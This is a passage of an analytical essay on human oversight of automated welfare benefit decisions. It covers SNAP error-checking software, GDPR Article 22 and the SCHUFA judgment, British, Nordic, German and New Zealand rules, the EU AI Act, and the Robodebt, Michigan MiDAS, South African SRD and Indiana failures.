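The extra checks take staff time and can delay payments. U.S. Digital Response expects longer processing times but lists the burden on claimants as unknown. Even a small shortage of reviewers can cause a long wait. If an office sends 200 cases a week to a team that can review 180, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 cases are waiting, and a new case waits more than a week before its review begins. For a household that has run out of food, a week's delay may do more harm than a small error in the decision.

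U.S. Digital Response therefore advises states to look for cases that are very unlikely to contain errors and take them out of the sample. It also suggests tracking the share of reviews that find a significant error and the average time a case waits. In North Carolina, it recommended a small pilot in which an experienced reviewer would take over a case, finish it and give the original caseworker feedback.

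A cheaper option is to help caseworkers check their own work. The case summary could highlight earnings and housing costs, for instance, or warn that an address has changed. This avoids the queue, but no second person checks the decision, so a caseworker who has misunderstood a rule will probably make the same mistake when she looks at the summary.

### Software as the second reader

Some states now reverse the usual order by having software check the cases that staff have prepared for errors. Marketplace has reported that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to detect mistakes before benefits go out.

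Congress gave states a strong financial reason to do this. The federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 a 2025 law will require most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of that cost. The error rate is the percentage of benefits that states pay above or below the correct amount (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*). Nine states have rates low enough to avoid paying.

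The national error rate was 10.6 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. For a state that distributes $1 billion in benefits a year, a 15 per cent share would cost $150 million. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* notes that Congress let states with particularly high error rates wait up to two more years, so some states with better records will have to pay sooner.

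Michigan, where the rate was 9.53 per cent in 2024, uses a tool called MiCARA. It combines AI with rule-based indicators to look for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve a case. In March 2026, David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a Senate subcommittee that the tool had carried out 17,500 case reads in three months. He called this a massive improvement on what a person or a team could do in a year.

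The results of those reads are less clear. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links Knezek's figure of more than $150,000 in potential payment errors to about 1,500 case reads, while Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* links it to all 17,500. The tool found about $100 in potential errors per read on the first account and less than $9 on the second. The figure doesn't show how many of these potential errors a caseworker later confirmed.

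Blake also reports that Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. Because most cases are correct, even a low rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose the software checks 1,000 cases, of which 100 contain an error, and flags 70 of these along with 10 per cent of the other 900. Caseworkers then receive 160 flags, of which 90 are false. Caseworkers who trust the flags too much may hold up or cut correct payments, and those who tire of false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

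The state says the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. Phil Mayer, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, told Michigan Public that the group also wants evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. The group also wants to know whether the state obtained federal approval before using the tool. *AI SNAP Benefits FOIA* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan's public records request, quotes Knezek's statement that the tool would let the department "scan every single case in a perfect environment".

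Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS. According to the company's own announcement (SAS, 2026), the system analyses benefit determinations and scores them each month by how likely they are to be wrong. Staff can then start with the cases where an error is most likely and would cost the most. Because the system works on determinations caseworkers have already made, it resembles a targeted audit more than second-person verification.

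In the first two months, Nevada's caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments with the tool's help. That would be about $1.6 million over a year, which is little compared with the $52 million penalty the state could face. If the tool brought the error rate below 6 per cent, it would pay for itself many times over, even if it recovered very little money. The state says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays, but the announcement doesn't include a rate of false flags or a figure for underpayments. West Virginia has bought the same technology for nearly $900,000, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

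Software has advantages as a second reader. It can check every case, it doesn't become less thorough when errors are rare, and it isn't affected by a reluctance to offend colleagues. But it isn't fully independent of the caseworker if both rely on the same register, because an outdated wage figure will appear consistent in both checks. Caseworkers may also check less carefully if they know that software will check the case after them. Cymek mentions early research suggesting that people can make less effort when their partner is a machine.

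The penalty could distort the effect of these tools. The payment error rate, which decides a state's share, covers only benefits paid, and states measure wrongful refusals separately. If the software flags a family's income and a cautious caseworker refuses the claim, the case cannot add to the payment error rate, even if the family qualified. A state could therefore improve its rate while more eligible people go without food assistance. To check for this, the state would have to publish wrongful refusals alongside payment errors and compare both before and after it introduced the software.

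Researchers are also trying software that checks the reasons for a decision against the law. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built a prototype and applied it to 50 appeal cases from California's version of SNAP. A language model turns the regulations into formal rules. A separate program called a solver then tests whether the agency's explanation, the facts of the case and the rules can all be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies the smallest set of conflicting statements and the legal provision involved.

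The prototype found violations in explanations that seemed reasonable to human readers. A violation shows that the stated reasons don't justify the decision, although the decision may still be right for other reasons. Claimants had contested all 50 cases, so the cases can't show how common such violations are among ordinary decisions.

This approach could catch a mistake that the Norwegian rule would miss. If Amina's letter said that the agency had deducted 20 per cent of her earnings above 1,400, the solver would detect the conflict with the legal threshold of 1,500, even though no caseworker had handled the claim. But if the language model made the same mistake as the programmer when it turned the law into rules, the solver would find no error in her letter or the other 40,000.

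## When the law treats a decision as made by a person

No caseworker handled Amina's claim before she was awarded 550, so the decision was "solely automated", and checking her letter later would not change that. Under EU and UK data protection law, an agency needs legal authority or special safeguards to make such a decision, and the claimant gets extra rights. Accuracy doesn't affect the classification, so a correct award of 570 would also have been solely automated.

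### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. If Amina lived in the EU, her award would normally meet all three conditions. The article covers awards as well as refusals.

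In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the article's "right" not to be subject to such decisions is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the claimant doesn't invoke it. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Benefit agencies usually need legal authorisation, because someone who depends on the money can hardly refuse consent freely.

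A national law that authorises automated decisions must also protect the people they affect. Article 22 expressly grants a right to human intervention only where the agency relies on a contract or consent, but the court held that such laws must also provide this right, along with the rights to express a view and challenge the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as the health data used for disability benefits.

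The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by calling its score a preparatory step. The bank would then have to explain a calculation it generally knew nothing about.

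A benefit agency therefore can't rely on an employee's signature if a score has already settled the outcome. The judgment's scope is less clear. The court took the near-automatic refusals as given, so it didn't have to say how often a result must follow a score. It also stressed that three parties were involved. A court might treat a case differently when one agency both runs the model and makes the decision, since that agency can explain the score itself. I expect the judgment to apply there too, because the claimant is affected in the same way, but the court did not say so in this case.

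It is also unclear whether Article 22 covers plain rule engines. SCHUFA's scores were profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's circumstances or behaviour, while Amina's engine only applies a formula to her rent and earnings. The words "including profiling" in Article 22 suggest that it covers other automated processing too. But the recital the court relied on concerns decisions that evaluate "personal aspects", which fits a credit score better than a percentage of the rent.

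### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

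Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, including health data, are still restricted. An agency in Britain could therefore automate a housing claim like Amina's more easily than a claim for a disability benefit. The effect on the claimant doesn't have to be harmful for a decision to count as significant, but the parallel rules for law enforcement in the Data Protection Act 2018 cover legal effects only if they are adverse.

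The Act doesn't specify how much a person has to do for their involvement to be meaningful. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide written with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that a review can't be a formality and that someone competent must do it promptly. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. Ministers can make regulations declaring that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations would give agencies certainty, but a government could also use them to classify a weak check as meaningful.

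### Four hard cases

Suppose a caseworker approves 600 results in a five-hour shift, one every 30 seconds, without opening any documents. Her approval is a token gesture, so the decisions are solely automated under the British test and very probably under the GDPR.

A quick check may still count as a decision by a person. If a benefit depends only on a child's date of birth, a caseworker can compare the form with the register in ten seconds and stop the payment if they differ. A low override rate isn't conclusive by itself. A court would need to know what evidence the caseworker saw, whether she could change the result, and what happened when she did. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so an agency with no such records would be in a weak position.

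At Nav, a caseworker resolved one action point in Lise's case by confirming the due date on her health card, and the software decided the rest. A person was involved in the case, but it's less clear that anyone was involved in the decision. If supplying one fact were enough to count as involvement in the decision, hardly any benefit decision would be solely automated, because someone nearly always types something in.

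In the claim that stopped over membership of the national insurance scheme, by contrast, the caseworker weighed conflicting evidence on a legal condition that could decide the whole claim. That looks like meaningful involvement, even though software checked the other conditions and issued the decision. But if the claim failed on a condition that only the software had tested, the caseworker's judgement would have contributed nothing to the refusal. A sensible test is whether the person exercised judgement on a point that determined the result. Neither Article 22 nor the British Act contains that test, so an agency that wants to be safe should give claimants like Lise the same rights as Sara, whose claim nobody saw.

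A caseworker replaces Amina's income of 1,800 with 2,100, and an approver who sees only the change confirms the new figure. The involvement of two people does not by itself mean that the law treats the decision as made by a person. If the caseworker properly assessed the conflicting evidence, her own involvement may be enough. If she copied the figure from the register without thinking, an approver who only checks that she copied it correctly adds very little. The approver's power to block the payment matters more if the approver can also see the payslips and question the rest of the decision.

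Each decision must be classified separately. An agency may have two people verify every manual change, but this does not affect how claims that nobody changed are classified.

If an agency refuses 98 of every 100 claims with a score above 0.8, after an employee has looked at each one, the score itself may be the decision under the SCHUFA reasoning. The agency could answer that its employees investigated independently and found that the score was right. It could test this by hiding the score from some of them and checking whether they still refused the same claims.

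DWP hides its risk rating from the staff who review requests for Universal Credit advances, so they can't simply adopt it as their answer, although it determines who faces a review. Hiding the rating makes it harder to call it a decision to refuse the advance, but sending a request for review could itself be a decision if the effects were serious enough. A one-day delay probably wouldn't be serious enough, but losing a main source of income for months while waiting for a check could be. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

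### Finland, Germany and Norway

European countries that let software decide claims alone must also specify which claims need a person. Finland, Germany and Norway have different rules for this.

Finland's rule, part of the Administrative Procedure Act since 2023, lets software decide a matter if it needs no case-by-case judgement or an official has already made that judgement. The authority must determine in advance which matters need no such judgement, and the software must follow rules that people wrote beforehand. This works well for action points, because a caseworker can decide whether Amina's brother belongs to her household without being treated as having made the whole decision.

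Section 31a of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code sets a special rule for social benefits. An authority may issue a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also take account of relevant facts the claimant has provided that the automated procedure would not pick up. In Germany, the agency would therefore have to consider Amina's comment about her brother, even if the form had no field for it, unless nothing in the comment box could affect the decision.

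The German rule for public administration in general is worded more strictly than the rule for social benefits. It allows automation only where a specific legal provision permits it, and it excludes decisions involving discretion or a margin of assessment. The social benefits rule does not expressly exclude these decisions, so more depends on what counts as a "reason" to involve an official. An agency that reads "reason" narrowly can automate a great deal.

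Norway has relied on separate provisions for individual sectors. Section 4a of the act that governs Nav allows the agency to automate the assessment of conditions that call for judgement only when the result is beyond doubt, so a caseworker would have to assess them in borderline cases.

All three rules depend on somebody deciding beforehand what requires judgement. If the Finnish authority wrongly concludes that household membership never requires judgement, its software will process thousands of claims on that basis. Nav's developers had the same difficulty when they were unsure whether they had the authority to turn "strong welfare reasons" into a checklist. The German duty to consider unusual facts offers some protection against such mistakes, provided the agency has a way to notice those facts.

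### Public employees and SNAP

The law governing SNAP, the American food assistance program, regulates who employs the people who make the decision. The Food and Nutrition Act requires the state staff who certify households to work under a merit system, in which the government hires and promotes employees based on their qualifications. Federal regulations bar volunteers and anyone else who isn't a state employee from conducting certification interviews or certifying applicants.

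The merit-system requirement is stricter than Article 22 in one respect, because a state can't replace its employees simply by passing a law with safeguards. This is why Georgia's robot prepares a renewal but a state employee approves it. The requirement is weaker in another respect, because it concerns the employee's status and not how long she must spend on a case or what evidence she must look at. It wouldn't prevent a merit-system employee from approving 600 cases in a shift.

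The rule also allows software to heavily influence the decision. An engine may calculate the benefit and a model may flag an error before the employee certifies the household. Michigan says the eligibility specialist remains responsible for the decision, which is consistent with the federal rule but isn't evidence that she catches the software's mistakes.

Congress left the merit-system requirement in place when it changed SNAP's financing in 2025. Some members of Congress have proposed letting short-staffed states use contractors. That would allow different people to do the work, but it would not allow software to certify a household alone.

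### New Zealand's 2026 law

New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* defines an automated decision as one without "substantial human involvement". The earlier law let the Ministry of Social Development use automated decisions only for listed matters. The bill repealed that list and let the ministry approve software for any decision under the legislation it administers, and for assistance programmes that have no basis in legislation.

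Parliament passed the bill under urgency on 29 May 2026, the day of its first reading. It received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament, and is now the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act. Its main provisions took effect on 1 July. The rules on children turning 18 followed on 4 September, and those on medical evidence are due to start on 30 November.

Social Development Minister Louise Upston made the case for automation in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). The ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and staff still do unnecessary manual work. She argued that automation would reduce delays and errors, help people avoid debt, and give case managers more time to help clients into work. The Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026) reported that officials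 called the use of automated tools a "no-brainer".

Much of the planned work concerns regular reviews of people who already receive a benefit. The Ministry of Social Development (2026) listed the software's tasks in its disclosure statement on the bill:

| Process | What happens | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | The claimant confirms that her details are correct | Continues the benefit at the same rate |
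| Regular review | The claimant doesn't reply in time | Suspends the benefit |
| Medical review | The claimant sends a work capacity certificate and declares no changes | Processes the certificate |
| Medical review | The claimant doesn't reply in time | Suspends the benefit |
| End of school year | A dependent child turns 18 | Removes the child from the caregiver's benefit, unless the caregiver has shown that an exception applies |

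If a claimant reports a change, staff review the new information. Staff must also check the claim first if someone who receives only certain supplementary payments declares no income, or if certain details haven't changed for three years. These checks direct attention to claims where "no change" may be wrong.

The suspensions are harder to defend as routine. New Zealand lets software stop a claimant's income when she hasn't replied, whereas in Scotland software only makes decisions that favour the claimant. Software can detect that a reply is missing, but not that the letter went to an old address. The ministry must normally give 20 working days' notice, and a claimant with a good reason can get more time if she makes contact before the deadline. If she doesn't respond at all, the ministry will generally cancel her benefit after eight weeks.

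Greater efficiency in this bill is also not the main source of the expected savings. The ministry expected the wider package, which includes a 2025 law on reviews, to save NZ$158 million over five years after operating costs. Within this bill, only the rules on children turning 18 would produce savings, of about NZ$20.5 million. Those rules require the ministry to exclude a child unless the caregiver shows that an exception applies, so some of the savings could come from caregivers who qualify but don't reply and lose money they were owed.

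The main safeguard is a standard for the ministry's automated systems. It must cover seven topics, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight, and the ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission before approving it. Under the standard, if the ministry can't remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in a process, it must add substantial human involvement. People can still ask for a review of a decision and appeal.

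But the bill left the content of human oversight to that standard. Upston said the ministry would automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, yet the clause granting the general power contains no such limit. Finland and Norway put their limits in statute, where an agency can't change them on its own. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but was still concerned about how broad the power was. The ministry replied that, on balance, the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

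Green Party MP Ricardo Menéndez March argued in the party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026) that a computer can't weigh what a family needs or whether the rules fit its situation. This is a strong objection to automating hardship grants, which require that assessment, but a weaker one to automatically continuing a benefit when nothing has changed. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* criticised the lack of select committee hearings and public submissions. That criticism is difficult to answer, because outside scrutiny might have narrowed the general power before it became law.

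Some critics say the change allows artificial intelligence to decide benefits. The ministry said the changes wouldn't involve generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Excluding generative AI affects the kind of errors to expect, but a simple rule can also suspend a benefit wrongly.

The ministry began using its new authority at once. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) announced that from 1 July software would continue or suspend two benefits for people caring for children whose parents have died or can't support them. In September the ministry's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes* (2026) changed nine welfare programmes to fit the new rules on children turning 18.

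In August, a backlog at the ministry led to wrongful suspensions under the 2025 law on reviews. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) warned that a ministry that had lost hundreds of staff couldn't monitor more automation properly. The union attributed the damage to a law change "processed by real people", so the episode isn't evidence that software makes more mistakes. But it does show a danger in automating only one side of a review. If software suspends benefits on the deadline while replies wait for staff to open them, claimants who answered on time can lose their money.

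### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk most AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks may be exempt from this classification, unless they profile people.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, and watch for automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Another article requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

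Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a caseworker to approve every benefit. An agency might satisfy it with staff who monitor many decisions and intervene when something looks wrong, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the decisions they took no part in. A caseworker's approval that counts as human involvement under the GDPR might still not satisfy Article 14 if she had no training in the system's limits.

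The Act also doesn't cover all decision software. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The introductory recitals exclude systems that automatically carry out operations using only rules that people have defined. Amina's engine uses fixed percentages and a threshold, so it probably falls outside the definition. But the recitals count some logic-based systems as AI if they infer from encoded knowledge, so a product called a "rule engine" could still be an AI system. Software that chains many rules together to reach a new conclusion is harder to classify.

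As a result, Article 14 may require trained overseers for a model that recommends a decision on one person's claim, but not for the engine that underpaid 40,000 households. An agency that uses both would do better to apply the same oversight to both, because errors in either can cost claimants money.

The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so a claimant who receives a solely automated decision before then can still rely on that article.

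## What happened where the human step was removed

The right to ask for human review does little to help claimants who never find out that a decision was wrong, or who can't prove it. Hundreds of thousands of Australians were in that position between 2015 and 2019, after a government department replaced its investigators' enquiries with a calculation. Michigan, South Africa and Indiana also took staff out of part of their benefit systems. All four changes ended in court cases, official reviews or a government retreat, so we can ask whether keeping staff involved would have prevented the harm.

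### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years. Employers told the tax office what they had paid someone over a period, often a whole year, while benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. When the records didn't match, the department picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to give more detailed pay information. The department might claim money back only after these checks. This description comes from the Royal Commission that later investigated the Robodebt scheme, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) includes the Commission's overview.

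Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, dropped the officer's enquiries. The department sent the person the employer's figure and told her to explain the discrepancy online. If she didn't reply, couldn't disprove the figure or confirmed it, the software spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit she had received, and could add a 10 per cent penalty. The department left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

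The law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so the average was the wrong figure for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose Ben earns 2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, or 26,000 in total. He then loses his job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and claims a benefit that pays 500 a fortnight, minus half of any earnings above 200. He has no earnings while on the benefit, so he correctly receives 500 each fortnight.

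The software divides 26,000 by 26 and treats Ben as earning 1,000 every fortnight. On that income he would have been entitled to only 100, so he appears to have received 400 too much each time, or 5,200 in all. The penalty brings the bill to 5,720, although he owes nothing. Averaging also makes his earnings look too low while he was working, but he wasn't claiming then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

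Ben could clear his name with payslips if he still had them, but the scheme went back about five years and the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many people never answered. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent made contact, and some letters went to addresses that former claimants had left years before. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

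By then the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while that proposal was being drafted, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated.

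Newspapers were reporting false debts by December 2016, but the Ombudsman's report of April 2017 accepted that the system followed the law. Members of the appeals tribunal recognised the error and set aside individual debts. The department then recalculated those people's debts from other evidence but kept averaging everyone else's income. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on Australian social services, puts the share of robodebts that tribunals corrected at 0.05 per cent.

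Two Federal Court cases forced a change. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to seek review, publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and making a body responsible for auditing such systems. It also called for more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, and for staff to consider a person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt. None of its recommendations would require a person to approve every automated decision.

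### Fraud findings in Michigan

To find that a claimant committed fraud, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency has to establish that she received money she wasn't entitled to and that she meant to deceive. An investigator can contact her and ask about both. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS made many fraud findings without that step. According to Government Technology, it reviewed cases from as far back as 2007. The agency's consultants had reported that the original documents for some older claims were no longer available.

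Like Robodebt, the system made the mistake of averaging income, but over a shorter period. Michigan's employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency divided each quarter's total evenly among its weeks. For example, if Dana, another invented claimant, earns 6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight, averaging gives her 500 for every week. She therefore appears to have worked during all eight weeks of her claim and hidden it.

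Dana might not have known what she had to disprove. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, reports that the agency's notices didn't give the reason for a fraud finding. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for an inquiry. The first results, which covered 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, produced the widely quoted error rate of 93 per cent, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency then reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures:

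| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These findings, together with 4,955 cases that had gone to appeal, concerned 49,910 people. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. It had already stopped using software alone to decide cases in August 2015, and a 2017 federal court settlement made that change binding. Only trained staff now make fraud findings.

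The reversal rate may be lower because investigators helped or because they received stronger cases, since the cases were not assigned at random. The table also leaves out cases that the software flagged and an investigator then dropped, because the agency reviewed only cases that ended in a fraud finding.

This omission makes a large difference. Suppose the software sends investigators 1,000 accusations, of which 850 are wrong, the same share as in the cases it decided alone. If the investigators reject 732 of the wrong accusations, or 86 per cent, 118 remain alongside 150 correct ones, and 44 per cent of the findings are wrong, which matches Michigan's figure. But if only 44 per cent of the accusations they received were wrong, investigators could also have produced that figure by approving everything. The reversal rate therefore can't show how well they checked. Still, the agency later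 withdrew more than four in ten of the accusations that had passed through an investigator, so an investigator's involvement was a poor guarantee that an accusation was correct.

The reasons for the reversals suggest what the investigators missed. Partway through the review, the agency had examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5 per cent of them. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that share held in the final count, averaging would explain about 32 of the 44 reversals in every 100 cases. In these cases, staff had been working with the same misleading figures as the software. Another 15 per cent followed when the agency reached the claimant and got new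 information. An investigator with more time might have caught this kind of error.

A reversal doesn't prove that the person was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were reluctant to supply one. The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. If so, the most common mistake was about intent, which can't be determined from wage data.

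### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

This grant was new, so the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) had no established casework to remove. The government created the grant in May 2020 for unemployed adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic, and it paid 350 rand a month. At first, people could apply electronically or by any other available means, and SASSA verified their income with banks and government databases (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*).

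The government then removed the remaining points at which a person could intervene. From August 2021 applicants could appeal only electronically and could not submit new evidence. From April 2022 they could apply only online. If the bank check and the database check gave different results, the bank check took precedence, and no staff member reviewed the conflict.

The bank check detected deposits but not the reasons for them. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that it could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The income limit is now 624 rand a month. If Thandi, an invented applicant with no income, receives 700 rand from a cousin to buy their grandmother's medicine, the check puts her over the limit. She can't submit the pharmacy receipt on appeal, so her appeal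 will also be rejected.

Nobody has counted how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved about 69 per cent of applications in both months, so approvals fell in line with applications. A count of wrong refusals would miss the many people who must have stopped applying, perhaps because they couldn't use the online form or because the new rules also cut the income threshold from 595 to 350 rand.

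Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court. During the hearing the government's lawyers conceded that the appeal procedure was too narrow and would have to be reconsidered. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the court held that the online-only system was irrational and illegal, and that the bank verification and flawed database checks were unlawful and designed to exclude eligible people. Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the court required SASSA to let unsuccessful applicants present new evidence on appeal.

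Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes Judge Leonard Twala's finding that the agencies had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to reduce uptake among people who qualified. The government defends the checks as due diligence that keeps out people who don't qualify.

Claimants have not yet benefited from the judgment, because the government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved its decision. Three months later, the Department of Social Development was still waiting for the ruling before finalising a permanent income support policy (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The court could still overturn the findings against the vetting system.

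### Indiana's call centres

Indiana took benefit decisions away from local caseworkers but still had people working in the process. Until the state's welfare modernisation of 2006 to 2009, caseworkers met applicants for food assistance and Medicaid face to face and decided whether they qualified. Some claimants accused caseworkers of racial and class bias, and Governor Mitch Daniels complained of fraud, high error rates and poor service. He signed a $1.4 billion contract with a group of companies led by IBM, which replaced the face-to-face decisions with online applications, document processing and call centres staffed by private employees.

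Virginia Eubanks, a prominent critic of automated welfare, describes what followed. Documents disappeared or became illegible during faxing and scanning. Call-centre staff rang hours or days after the appointed time, and anyone who missed the call could lose benefits for "failure to cooperate". Targets for quick decisions encouraged staff to use that reason to clear the backlog. A deaf woman lost food assistance and Medicaid because she couldn't complete a telephone interview. An eighty-year-old woman lost Medicaid because she didn't ring a hotline while in hospital with heart failure.

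Even a small loss rate affects many claims when each one needs several documents. Suppose each claim needs ten documents and the system loses 2 per cent of them. About 18 per cent of claims will then lack at least one document (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A caseworker who met the applicant last week can ring her for another copy, but a call-centre employee who has never seen the file can't tell whether the applicant or the scanner caused the gap.

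Eubanks reports that the state denied benefits to more than 700,000 people in the first three years. That total doesn't separate wrongful refusals from correct ones, and there is no comparable figure for the caseworkers' last three years. Applications also more than doubled at the time because of the recession, wider eligibility for food assistance and the floods of 2008, so the old offices would have struggled too.

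The failures became public through claimants' complaints and class actions. State senators proposed a law that would have put a caseworker back in every township office. The governor ended the contract after three years and introduced a hybrid system, which kept online applications but brought back in-person eligibility decisions.

### What a caseworker could have changed

A compliance officer doing the old job would have spared Ben his debt by asking him or his employer when he had worked, but an officer who merely approved the software's result would not have. Australia tried something close to the second arrangement in 2015, when the department ran a manual version of Robodebt before the online one. Staff handled the cases, but if the person didn't respond, they still relied on the employer's total to raise a debt, so Ben would have received the same bill. The department later hired large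 numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries about the online scheme, but it kept the unlawful averaging rule that caused the harm.

The old officers' slowness had also protected claimants, although nobody had designed it as a safeguard. They could review 20,000 files a year, so the department had to choose the cases with the strongest evidence. Once reviews cost almost nothing, it could pursue weak cases as well. The government planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken the officers 43 years. The Royal Commission thought that the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money that people really owed.

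In Michigan, too, much of the harm came from averaging, which continued even when investigators were involved. But the agency also needed someone to judge whether a person had meant to deceive. Weekly wage figures from employers would have removed Dana's false overpayment without an investigator, but they would not have shown whether another claimant, who really had received too much, had lied or misunderstood the form.

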